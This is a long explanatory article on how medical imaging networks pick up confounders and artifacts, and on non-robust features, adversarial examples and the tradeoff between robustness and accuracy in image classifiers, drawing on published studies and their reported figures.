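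To find out what the network had detected, the researchers showed people pairs of computer-generated faces with different predicted chances of jail and asked them to describe the difference. Tests on the real photographs supported two of the descriptions. Defendants who looked well-groomed or had fuller faces were more likely to be released. Race, other demographic facts, and the facial traits that psychologists had already studied did not explain these effects, and people who worked in the courts had not known about them.

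A judge asked to mark the relevant evidence in a case file would presumably mark the charge and the criminal record and leave out the defendant's photograph. Limiting a model to that evidence would suit a program that advises judges on whom to release, because nobody should go to jail for being badly groomed. But it would be wrong for a researcher who wants to know how judges decide, since it would hide one of the strongest influences on them. As with asthma, whether to exclude the feature depends on what the model is for.

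### Three kinds of ignorance

In the courts, judges could see the evidence and were evidently responding to it, but nobody had looked for its influence. The same is true of part of the retinal signal, since vessel angles and color were already measurable. This kind of ignorance is the easiest to correct, because once someone has run the comparison, an expert can check the feature and revise the mask.

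Other parts of the retinal signal may be impossible for people to see. Korot and colleagues set aside 714 UK Biobank photographs that were too poor for specialists to examine properly, and their network still identified the person's sex in 77.0% of them. Specialists could not mark the right evidence in such pictures however carefully they looked, so the only way to judge such a feature is to test it on new data.

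In the knee and breast cases, experts could see the tissue, but the accepted grading scale led them to focus on other features. Asking more experts would not have helped, because they all learned the same scale. Researchers found the omission by using outcomes that did not depend on the scale, such as patients' own reports of pain or how long they lived. Without such an outcome, a developer may not notice the problem, because a knee model restricted to bone spurs and the gap between the bones could match radiologists' grades almost perfectly and still miss much of what makes patients' knees hurt.

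## Telling an overlooked signal from an artifact of the data

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling (2024) later used the same collection of knee X-rays as Pierson and colleagues, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, to show how misleading such findings can be. They trained networks to predict from the X-rays which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer. A knee joint shows neither habit, yet the networks reached AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Medical Independent (2025). The Canadian researchers' network had scored 0.66 and 0.73 at telling men's retinas from women's, so nobody could tell from these numbers alone which network had found something real.

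Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own hospital group, points to confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinic markers. A confounder varies along with the label and can produce a link that has nothing to do with the knee. Suppose, with invented figures, that 63% of patients who avoid beans and 37% of those who eat them go to clinic A, and everyone else goes to clinic B. A network that recognized only the clinic would have an AUC of 0.63, and it would do equally well on held-back X-rays from the same two clinics.

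Removing the confounders helped only marginally, because the networks then used other patterns they had previously ignored. They could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. Murphy's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* quotes the group's conclusion that deep learning "was designed for prediction, not hypothesis testing".

### Pneumonia and COVID-19 at other hospitals

The same fault is harder to notice when the prediction makes medical sense. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia model that recognized hospitals by a metal token. The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was the label for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images,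 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any X-ray, gives 0.861 on the two-hospital images. That ranking can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital, and within each hospital the network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Networks trained on each hospital alone had scored 0.802 and 0.750, so pooling the data did little or nothing to improve detection within either hospital.

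Zech and colleagues then built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had the same overall pneumonia rate, but they varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
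| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A developer who picked the network that scored best on familiar hospitals would have chosen the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is consistent.

In 2020, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays, but they had taken the images of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. This came close to the worst case for telling signal from artifact, because any systematic difference between the collections, such as the lettering on the images, predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset with 408 images of COVID-19 patients, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images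 from NIH.

DeGrave and colleagues' networks did very well on held-back images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. A difference in what "COVID-19" meant, rather than reliance on artifacts, could have explained the drop, since the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and published images tend to show obvious disease. To check, they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The drop remained. It also appeared when they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the others, although the Spanish images all came from one region.

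### Outside data

The usual first check is to test the model on data from elsewhere, which exposes any feature that predicts the label only where the training data came from. This revealed most of the problem in both lung studies. A model that passes may have a less impressive score on its developers' own data. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the developers' own source and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside collections.

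Developers still can't assume that a model will pass a test on data from another source. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several network designs on four public collections of chest X-rays. All did well on the collection they were trained on and much worse on the others. Models trained on a Spanish collection lost more than 0.5 in area under the precision-recall curve when tested on two American ones. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well a model finds sick patients without raising false alarms.

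Some artifacts, however, also appear in data from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, at new hospitals too. If men are infected more often everywhere, a network can pass the outside test by recognizing men. Zech and colleagues describe a more dangerous case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube. It would pass at every hospital that treats patients the same way, but in an emergency department it could miss the patients who have no tube yet and most need the diagnosis. As with asthma, the feature stops working when someone uses the model to decide on treatment.

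Failing the test does not prove that a feature is an artifact either. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), the AUC of a COVID-19 model fell from 0.76 to 0.67 between two sets of patients at the same institution. A new camera, a different mix of patients or bad luck in the choice of training data can weaken a real signal.

### Matching on confounders

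If a feature helps a model predict only because it stands in for something else, it should stop helping among patients who are alike in that respect. Zech and colleagues applied this idea when they gave both hospitals the same pneumonia rate. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, applied it to ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks can predict a patient's sex from these videos and, less well, race.

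On videos from another medical center, the networks had an AUC of 0.85 for predicting sex and between 0.63 and 0.71 for predicting race. That test alone might have suggested that hearts differ by race. The researchers then varied how sex and race overlapped in the training data. When each racial group was half male, the AUC for recognizing white patients was 0.57. As the training data approached a split in which all white patients were men and all other patients were women, that AUC rose toward 0.84, the networks' AUC for sex itself. In the reverse experiment, changing the racial mix hardly affected the prediction of sex.

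This shows that a confounder can produce a convincing score for race. But sex explains only a little of the score in the original data, where the AUC was 0.59 before matching. Other confounders may explain more. A simple regression on patients' recorded diagnoses alone, without images, reached 0.62.

Matching works only for confounders that somebody has thought of and recorded. *RoentMod*, a study of artificially edited chest X-rays, provides a useful starting list: differences between hospitals and wards, patients' age, sex and size, and medical devices visible in the image. Hill's group tried to remove several confounders and still found others. Matching can also remove real signal. Men's eyes are longer on average, so comparing only men and women with eyes of equal length would erase any part of the retinal signal that depends on length, even though that part is a real difference between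 the sexes.

### Removing or altering the feature

Another approach is to change the suspected feature and see whether the answer changes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small markers that show left and right between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The swap multiplied the odds of COVID-19 that the network gave the uninfected patient by about a million and divided the infected patient's odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and these swaps almost always had a smaller effect. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the images of infected patients, multiplied the odds by about 700.

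These edits show that the network relies on the marker, but not why the marker predicts the label. In this case the reason was obvious to any radiologist. But if nobody recognized the feature, the edits would give the same result whether it was a sign of disease or a trace of the scanner.

The same feature can also appear in several parts of an image. Zech and colleagues divided X-rays from NIH into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so erasing the metal token would have achieved little. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports a similarly persistent signal in networks that recognize a patient's race from X-rays and scans. The networks performed worse when researchers hid parts of the image, blurred it or added noise, but the signal remained, and nobody knows what it is. Hiding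 the rest of the image also can't reveal a shortcut inside the correct region. *Mask of Truth* used this test and found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays but none in photographs of eyes with glaucoma, and warns that a network may be using the wrong feature of the correct region.

### Naming the feature

Someone has to suspect a feature before altering it. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) describes a method developed at Google for finding suspect features automatically, and applies it to eight predictions from photographs of the retina, photographs of the front of the eye, and chest X-rays.

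They first trained a classifier for each prediction and tested it on held-back images to check that it had learned something to explain. Next they trained an image generator, which turns a picture into a list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. The generator's training loss was high if the copy looked different from the original or if the classifier gave the two different answers, so the generator had to preserve the details that affected the classifier's answer.

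Each of the generator's internal settings controls some aspect of the picture. A program raised and lowered each setting and recorded how the classifier's prediction changed. It kept the settings that often shifted the predicted probability by more than 0.15 and dropped those that shifted it in inconsistent directions. This left a short list of separate attributes, and the researchers could illustrate each one with two images of the same eye or chest, one with more of the attribute and one with less. These pairs show what changes in the image, whereas a heat map shows only which areas the network relies on.

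In the last step, a panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a medical specialist reviewed the pairs. The specialist described each attribute, and the panel discussed why it might predict the label. Some attributes were familiar, such as the spokes of a cataract, which suggested that the method was working. Explaining others took social science as well as medicine. In photographs of the front of the eye, thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low levels of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Low hemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and thicker eyeliner also made the network more likely to predict that the patient was a woman. The panel therefore suspected a confounder, which developers would have to address before using such a model.

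Another attribute, a pale ring around the cornea that usually comes with age, lowered the predicted chance of poorly controlled blood sugar, even though blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel suspected that the screening program supplying the photographs had sent its sickest patients elsewhere, so that the older people who remained were unusually healthy.

The network that predicted sex from retinal photographs had an AUC of 0.94. Its predictions moved toward male when more blood vessels were visible in the choroid, the layer behind the retina. According to Lang and colleagues, earlier research had suggested the reverse, and the panel suspected that the pattern came from the dataset, in which men and women might differ in eye length, shortsightedness or pigmentation. That suspicion also needs testing, because the network's behavior fits Yamashita and colleagues' explanation of why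 men's retinas are redder. A panel that judges findings by earlier research can mistake a real difference for an artifact, just as it can accept an artifact because it seems plausible.

Naming a feature gives people something specific to check and can reveal a confounder that no doctor would have thought to record, but it does not show that the feature is real. Lang and colleagues offer their interpretations as hypotheses and did not test them. They also found attributes that experts could see changing but could not describe. Their generator needs standardized pictures, so it is unsuitable for skin photos taken at varying angles and in varying light.

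### Measuring the feature on new cases and teaching it

Once a feature has a name, researchers can measure it in new patients. This eliminates descriptions that fitted the first images only by chance, as it did most of the Canadian study's hypotheses about the retina. It does not eliminate confounders that are also present in the new patients. If researchers measured eyeliner in a thousand new photographs, it would probably still correlate with low hemoglobin. They would also have to match women by age and check whether those who wear eyeliner have less hemoglobin than those who don't.

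The last test is to teach people the feature and see whether they predict better, as the ophthalmologists did after training on the retina. If they improve, the description captures something visible that people can use without the network. A doctor who can see the feature can also notice when the model misreads it. Lang and colleagues cite a precedent from 2023, in which pathologists validated a machine-learned feature for judging the risk of colon cancer. But people can also learn an artifact, and eyeliner would be easy to learn. Failing to teach a feature is only weak evidence against it, since a pattern can be too faint or too spread out for people to see.

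### Unfamiliar features as hypotheses

Developers can let a network use any feature during research, find out which features it relies on, and treat each unfamiliar one as a hypothesis that has to pass the tests before anyone uses the model on patients. This is an alternative to forbidding in advance whatever experts do not recognize.

Scientists outside medicine have proposed much the same. Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, suggests comparing the data a model relies on with the data experts consider important, and investigating the differences. The proposal assumes that the model has learned something causal about the world, which was not true of the networks that predicted beans and beer. Mengaldo acknowledges that spurious correlations may lead scientists to pursue wrong answers.

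Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, put more weight on checking, and warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding. NUS CDE's *An explainable AI framework for scientific discovery and high-stakes applications* (2026), an account of the article from Mengaldo's university, describes their best example, a study of turbulent air. Researchers used an explanation method to find the airflow patterns that most influenced a network's predictions. They then trained a second system to disrupt those patterns, and it reduced drag more than a system trained to reduce drag directly. This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the feature and the outcome changed, a test that doctors can't run on the vessels in a patient's retina.

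The same account describes an earlier study in which several explanation tools highlighted different parts of one heart recording when explaining the same prediction by the same model. A hypothesis taken from only one of these tools might concern a feature the network never used, so researchers have to test whether the explanation is faithful to the model before they test the feature itself.

### When testing is impossible or too slow

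Sometimes no existing data can separate the signal from the artifact. In an article by the Allen School (2021), where the COVID-19 study was done, Janizek explains that the usual corrections fail when all the infected patients come from one source and all the others from another. The only remedy is new data. The researchers recommend that every participating hospital collect data from both infected and uninfected patients, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. That takes time, which is scarce in the first months of an epidemic.

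In other cases the outcome is slow or rare. Testing a feature that predicts ten-year survival means following new patients for ten years, unless a hospital has kept old images from patients whose outcomes are known. Even when an outside collection exists, it may be too small. With only 39 cases of pneumonia in Indiana, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled network's AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885, which includes both a serious drop and a mild one. Some tests would also be unethical, as in the asthma case.

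What to do then depends on how much harm a mistake would cause and on the alternatives. Doctors could diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test, so they lost little by leaving the X-ray models unused, and DeGrave thought their clinical use was rare or nonexistent. Where there is no good alternative, a hospital might accept an untested feature for a decision that is easy to reverse, such as whose X-ray a radiologist reads first, but refuse it for a decision to send a patient home. If developers exclude a feature because it is untested, they should record that reason so that someone allows the feature when the data arrive. But they may not be able to exclude it, because a network can replace each blocked shortcut with another, as the knee networks did. The hospital then has to decide whether to use the model at all.

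## Predictive patterns that people cannot see: non-robust features

Eyeliner and vessel angles are easy to measure once somebody has thought of them, but networks that classify photographs also rely on patterns that nobody can point out, even while looking at the picture. Researchers found these patterns while studying how to make networks fail.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reproduces the best-known case, a photograph of a panda. After researchers changed its pixels by amounts too small to see, a network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

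The attacker uses the input gradient, which Ross and colleagues penalize, because it shows which way to change each pixel to make the wrong answer more likely. The attacker changes all the pixels slightly, recomputes the gradient and repeats, within a limit meant to keep the picture looking the same. One common limit caps the change to any single color value, often at 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Another caps the combined size of all the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, researchers often set this second limit at 0.5, with color values scaled from 0 to 1. Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 color values, so an attacker who spread the change evenly could move each one by 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, or about 2 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

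A model's standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each image within the limit.

Many researchers first saw adversarial examples as flaws in the networks, such as a side effect of overfitting to limited training data. This view made it hard to explain why an example made for one network often fools others with a different design and different training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and their coauthors proposed that the networks have all learned the same real patterns, and that the attacks reverse those patterns.

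### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature f as any function that turns an input x into a number, rescaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. The usefulness of a feature is

usefulness = average of y · f(x)

It is positive if the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. The robust version lets an attacker choose the worst permitted change δ for each input:

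robust usefulness = average of [the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all permitted δ]

A feature is useful if it correlates positively with the correct label, and robustly useful if that correlation stays positive when an attacker makes small changes to the input. A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive correlation that becomes negative under attack.

Suppose a network has to tell dogs (+1) from cats (−1) and can use two features, with invented figures.

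| | Ear shape | Faint texture |
|---|---|---|
| Average value for dogs | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Average value for cats | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Usefulness | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Most that a permitted change can shift the value | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Robust usefulness | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Ordinary training favors the texture because it selects features only for their usefulness. The attacker can change the texture so much because it consists of tiny differences in thousands of pixels, all of which can change at once. Changing the shape of an ear, by contrast, takes large changes to a few pixels.

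Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes to the input are permitted, and people choose those changes by whether the input still looks the same to them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. They point out that, for a network, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other equally predictive pattern.

### Images with only robust features

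Nobody knows what non-robust features look like, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network to remove them from photographs. They first produced a robust network by adversarial training, which attacks the training images at every step and adjusts the weights to give the right answer on the altered versions. The network learns not to rely on any pattern that the attack can reverse.

They then paired each training picture, say of a dog, with another picked at random, say of a ship. They altered the ship picture step by step until the last internal layer of the robust network responded to it almost as it did to the dog, and labeled the result "dog". Since they had picked the ship at random, what remained of it had no connection with the label, so only the features that the robust network used could help to predict "dog". As a control, they made a second set in the same way using an ordinary network.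 Finally, they trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robust-only images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
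| Ordinary training, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Training on robust-only images enabled a network to resist nearly half of the weaker attacks, even though it was trained without adversarial examples. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data. But the robust-only images gave much less protection than adversarial training did, and later work suggests that this gap is larger than it first appeared.

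### Relabeled images

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network. They then altered every training image, within the 0.5 limit, until that network assigned it to a different class, and relabeled the image with that class. A picture that people would still see as a dog might now be labeled "frog". The whole training set would look mislabeled to a human annotator, and nobody could have marked any part of a picture as a reason for its label.

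They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary test images with the correct labels. When they had chosen the new classes at random, the networks were 63.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% accurate on a set of larger photographs of nine groups of animals. Networks trained on the original images scored 95.3% and 96.6%, respectively.

A critic, Gabriel Goh, showed that some visible evidence can leak into this version. Visible features start out unrelated to the random labels, but the attack may make a dog look very slightly more like a frog, and a network could learn from that. A second version guards against the leak. In it, Ilyas and colleagues moved every class to the next one in the list, so that all dogs became frogs and all cats became deer. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call dogs frogs and get ordinary test images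 wrong. The new networks still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the larger photographs, so they had learned a good deal from the invisible pattern despite the conflicting visible evidence.

The result may also help explain why adversarial examples that fool one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the relabeled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images, as one would expect if different networks tend to learn the same faint patterns.

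The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the networks that predicted beer drinking from knee images would have passed this kind of test too. The experiment leaves open whether the patterns are features of dogs and frogs or results of how people gathered and processed the pictures.

### The theorem on robustness and accuracy

If networks get some of their accuracy from patterns that an attacker can reverse, making them robust should cost accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this can be unavoidable. In their invented dataset, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and each example has one strong feature and d weak ones:

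x1 = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x2, x3, …, x(d+1) = random draws from a normal distribution with mean η · y and variance 1

If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time, and any single weak feature is right about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 · y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the weak features.

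Now let an attacker shift every value by up to 2η = 0.06. The average of the weak features moves from 0.03 · y to −0.03 · y, and its sign is right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature moves at most from 1 to 0.94, which nobody could mistake for −1. For any classifier whatsoever, the theorem states:

if standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) · δ

With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard and robust accuracy.

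In 5% of examples, the strong feature points to the wrong label and only the weak features point to the right one. The 99% classifier is wrong on at most 1% of all examples, so it is wrong on at most a fifth of these. When the two kinds of evidence conflict, it therefore follows the weak features at least four times in five. The attacker then reverses the weak features in every example. In the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right, the evidence now conflicts in the same way, so the classifier again follows the weak features. It is right on at most a fifth of these, or 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of all examples. In the other 5%, all the evidence now points to the wrong label.

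The proof assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong, since with p = 1 accuracy and robustness would not conflict. It also assumes that an attacker can reverse every weak feature but not the strong one, and that no other feature in the dataset is both accurate and robust. When these conditions hold, more data does not remove the conflict. Whether photographs meet them is an empirical question. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar dataset for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, although only adversarial training finds it.

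Tsipras and colleagues' experiments on real images partly fit the theorem. With few training examples, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, because it kept the networks from learning chance patterns in a small sample. With the full training sets, it lowered standard accuracy. Human performance may not settle whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues note that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

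### Bugs

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with patterns in the data. Its method pushes an image toward the wrong class for one network while keeping the answers of ten others correct. The ten have the same design and training data as the target network and differ only in their random starting weights. The altered images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time, while images from a standard attack fooled a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment that pushes each image toward the next class and relabels it as that class. A new network trained on images from the standard attack scored 23.7% on ordinary test images, while one trained on images from the new attack scored only 2.5%.

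Nakkiran also built a dataset with no subtle patterns to learn. Every image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple rule can tell the two classes apart even after very large changes to the pixels. But when a network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels, changes about a hundredth that size flipped its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

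In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and denied having claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful pattern. They argued that if some do, fixing the bugs in networks will not eliminate adversarial examples.

Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty. For any robust feature, one can define another that matches it on all real images and differs only on altered ones, so every dataset contains non-robust features by definition. Engstrom and colleagues admit that their definition allows hybrids, which combine an informative robust part with a meaningless fragile part, but they answer that hybrids could not have produced their results. An attack would reverse only the meaningless part, leaving the informative part attached to the wrong label, and a network trained on such images would fail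 on ordinary ones. The case for non-robust features therefore depends on the 43.7% accuracy result, and the definition adds little to it.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often attacks use patterns in the data and how often they exploit quirks of a single network. For every network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starts and checked how much an altered image changed the copies' answers. If the answers changed about as much as they would between two real images of the two classes, the attack had used a pattern in the data. If they hardly changed, the attack had exploited a quirk of the original network. On CIFAR-10, about 64% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network exploited such quirks when each pixel could change by at most 1 step out of 255. The share fell to 40% at 3 steps, 15% at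 5 and 0.2% at 8.

Two further results support the distinction. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated or recolored the altered images slightly, those from a standard attack kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while 86% of the deliberately made bugs went back to the right one. New networks trained on relabeled images from the standard attack again learned to classify ordinary images (62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones), but networks trained on relabeled bugs scored at about chance or below (11.3% and 7.8%). Accuracy with shifted labels has ranged from 24% to 44% across the three studies, which used different networks and attacks. All three figures are far above what a network that had learned only the visible shapes would score.

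### Shortcuts tied to one kind of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. They used three such methods, which train a network to recognize two altered versions of the same picture as related, to fill in hidden parts of a picture, or to remove noise. They made robust-only and non-robust-only images as in the first experiment and trained networks on them with each method and with ordinary labeled training. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with ordinary images.

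On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the ordinary accuracy under all four training methods, while non-robust features kept only 31% under the worst one. On a harder dataset, non-robust features kept 65% with labeled training but only 7% with the method that matches altered versions of images. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training, and that a truly useful feature should work for many kinds.

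That is a stricter test than predicting the label, and "shortcut" means something different here. The gray square fails when the data change, whereas the patterns in this study still predict the labels of new images but lose most of their usefulness when the learning method changes. The result is no objection for a developer who only wants correct labels on similar images, but it is a reason for doubt for someone who wants to know whether the pattern reflects anything about dogs.

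The findings from the robust-only images have held up less well than those from the relabeled ones. Crawford and colleagues repeated the first experiment with a limit of 8 steps per color value, and robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the networks trained on the robust-only images were using non-robust features again. Their explanation is that a visible pattern consists partly of many faint ones, and a network with no other constraint can pick out the faint ones. Training a model only on pictures that people can interpret therefore does not make it use the patterns that people see.

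### Artifacts

The philosopher Buckner objects to treating every pattern as either signal or noise. Artifacts are a third kind of pattern, which arises when a method of observation interacts with the thing observed. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light was and how strong, though there was no flare in the scene. A similar artifact appears when engineers approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves. The sum overshoots near the jump, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot marks where the jump is but gives a false value for the signal there. Both artifacts are predictive, but they mislead anyone who takes them for features of the world.

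Non-robust features could be artifacts of how networks process images, or they could be real features that people lack the senses to detect. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of color-sensing cell and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Buckner gives the example of protein folding, where a deep learning system beat the established models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. Buckner speculates that the system may have used complex patterns, spread along the whole protein chain, that people cannot grasp. Refusing to use such patterns because they are unfamiliar could hold back scientific progress.

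Buckner suggests three ways to tell the cases apart. Researchers can work out which design choices in a network produce which patterns, as when they traced checkerboard marks in computer-generated images to one setting. They can check whether the same pattern appears under very different methods. They can also intervene on the pattern. A chemist who could use a pattern to produce a chosen fold would have strong evidence that it was real. Researchers have in effect run the second test on photographs, with mixed results. The patterns recur across random starts and network designs, but Li and colleagues found that they largely disappear when the kind of training changes.

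Buckner adds that whether something is an artifact depends on what someone is trying to do. A director may want lens flares in a film, and an engineer who only needs to find the jump can use the overshoot.

### Whether people see the changes

Psychologists have tested whether these patterns are invisible to people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that fool networks, including collages and what looks like television static, and asked them to guess the machine's label. They guessed better than chance across eight experiments. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between people and images. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as color, and when the researchers controlled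 the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

Many of those images looked strange to everyone. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) instead used ordinary photographs with pixel values changed by at most 2 to 16 steps out of 255. In one experiment, 389 people saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph and could look as long as they liked. The researchers had altered one version to make networks see, say, a sheep and the other to make them see a chair, though the photograph showed neither. When asked which looked more like a sheep, people chose the version the networks would have chosen about six percentage points more often than chance. The effect grew with the size of the change. Damage to the picture alone cannot explain the effect, because both versions were altered.

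People are slightly sensitive to some of the same patterns, but they could not use them to label a picture, and such a small bias would never show up in an annotation mask.

Some attacks are easy to see. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of images from "unrestricted" attacks, which do not have to keep each pixel close to its original value. People easily told these images from real photographs, although the attacks' developers had called them imperceptible. Even attacks within the usual limits on pixel changes sometimes change what people see. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) had people classify the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images, out of 10,000, that the best network of the time had got wrong. People did about 25% worse on these images than on the unaltered versions. If they classified all the other attacked images correctly,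 their accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. To get a perfect robust score, a network would then have to give some images their original labels even though they no longer look like what those labels describe.

### What robust training gives up

Adversarial training enforces a version of the rule that a model may use only what people can see, without needing annotation masks. People choose only how much an input may change, and training removes the model's reliance on any feature that a change of that size can reverse.

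Adversarial training keeps a model from relying on faint patterns, but it does not limit the model to good evidence. In the digit images with gray squares, neighboring shades were 25 steps apart, so an attacker limited to 8 steps could not turn one shade into another. A model trained against that attacker should still be able to use the squares as a shortcut, and a wolf classifier could presumably still rely on the snow in the background.

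One benefit of adversarial training is easier oversight. Tsipras and colleagues found that the input gradients of robust networks agree much better with what people see in a picture. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of an ordinary network can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model, because the model uses patterns that mean nothing to people. On this view, training an ordinary network to produce sensible heat maps hides some of the evidence it uses, while adversarial training changes which evidence it uses.

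*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured what image classifiers lose by being robust. It compared the 186 models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each of three image collections, as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs.

| Images and limit per color value | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, standard accuracy |
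|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

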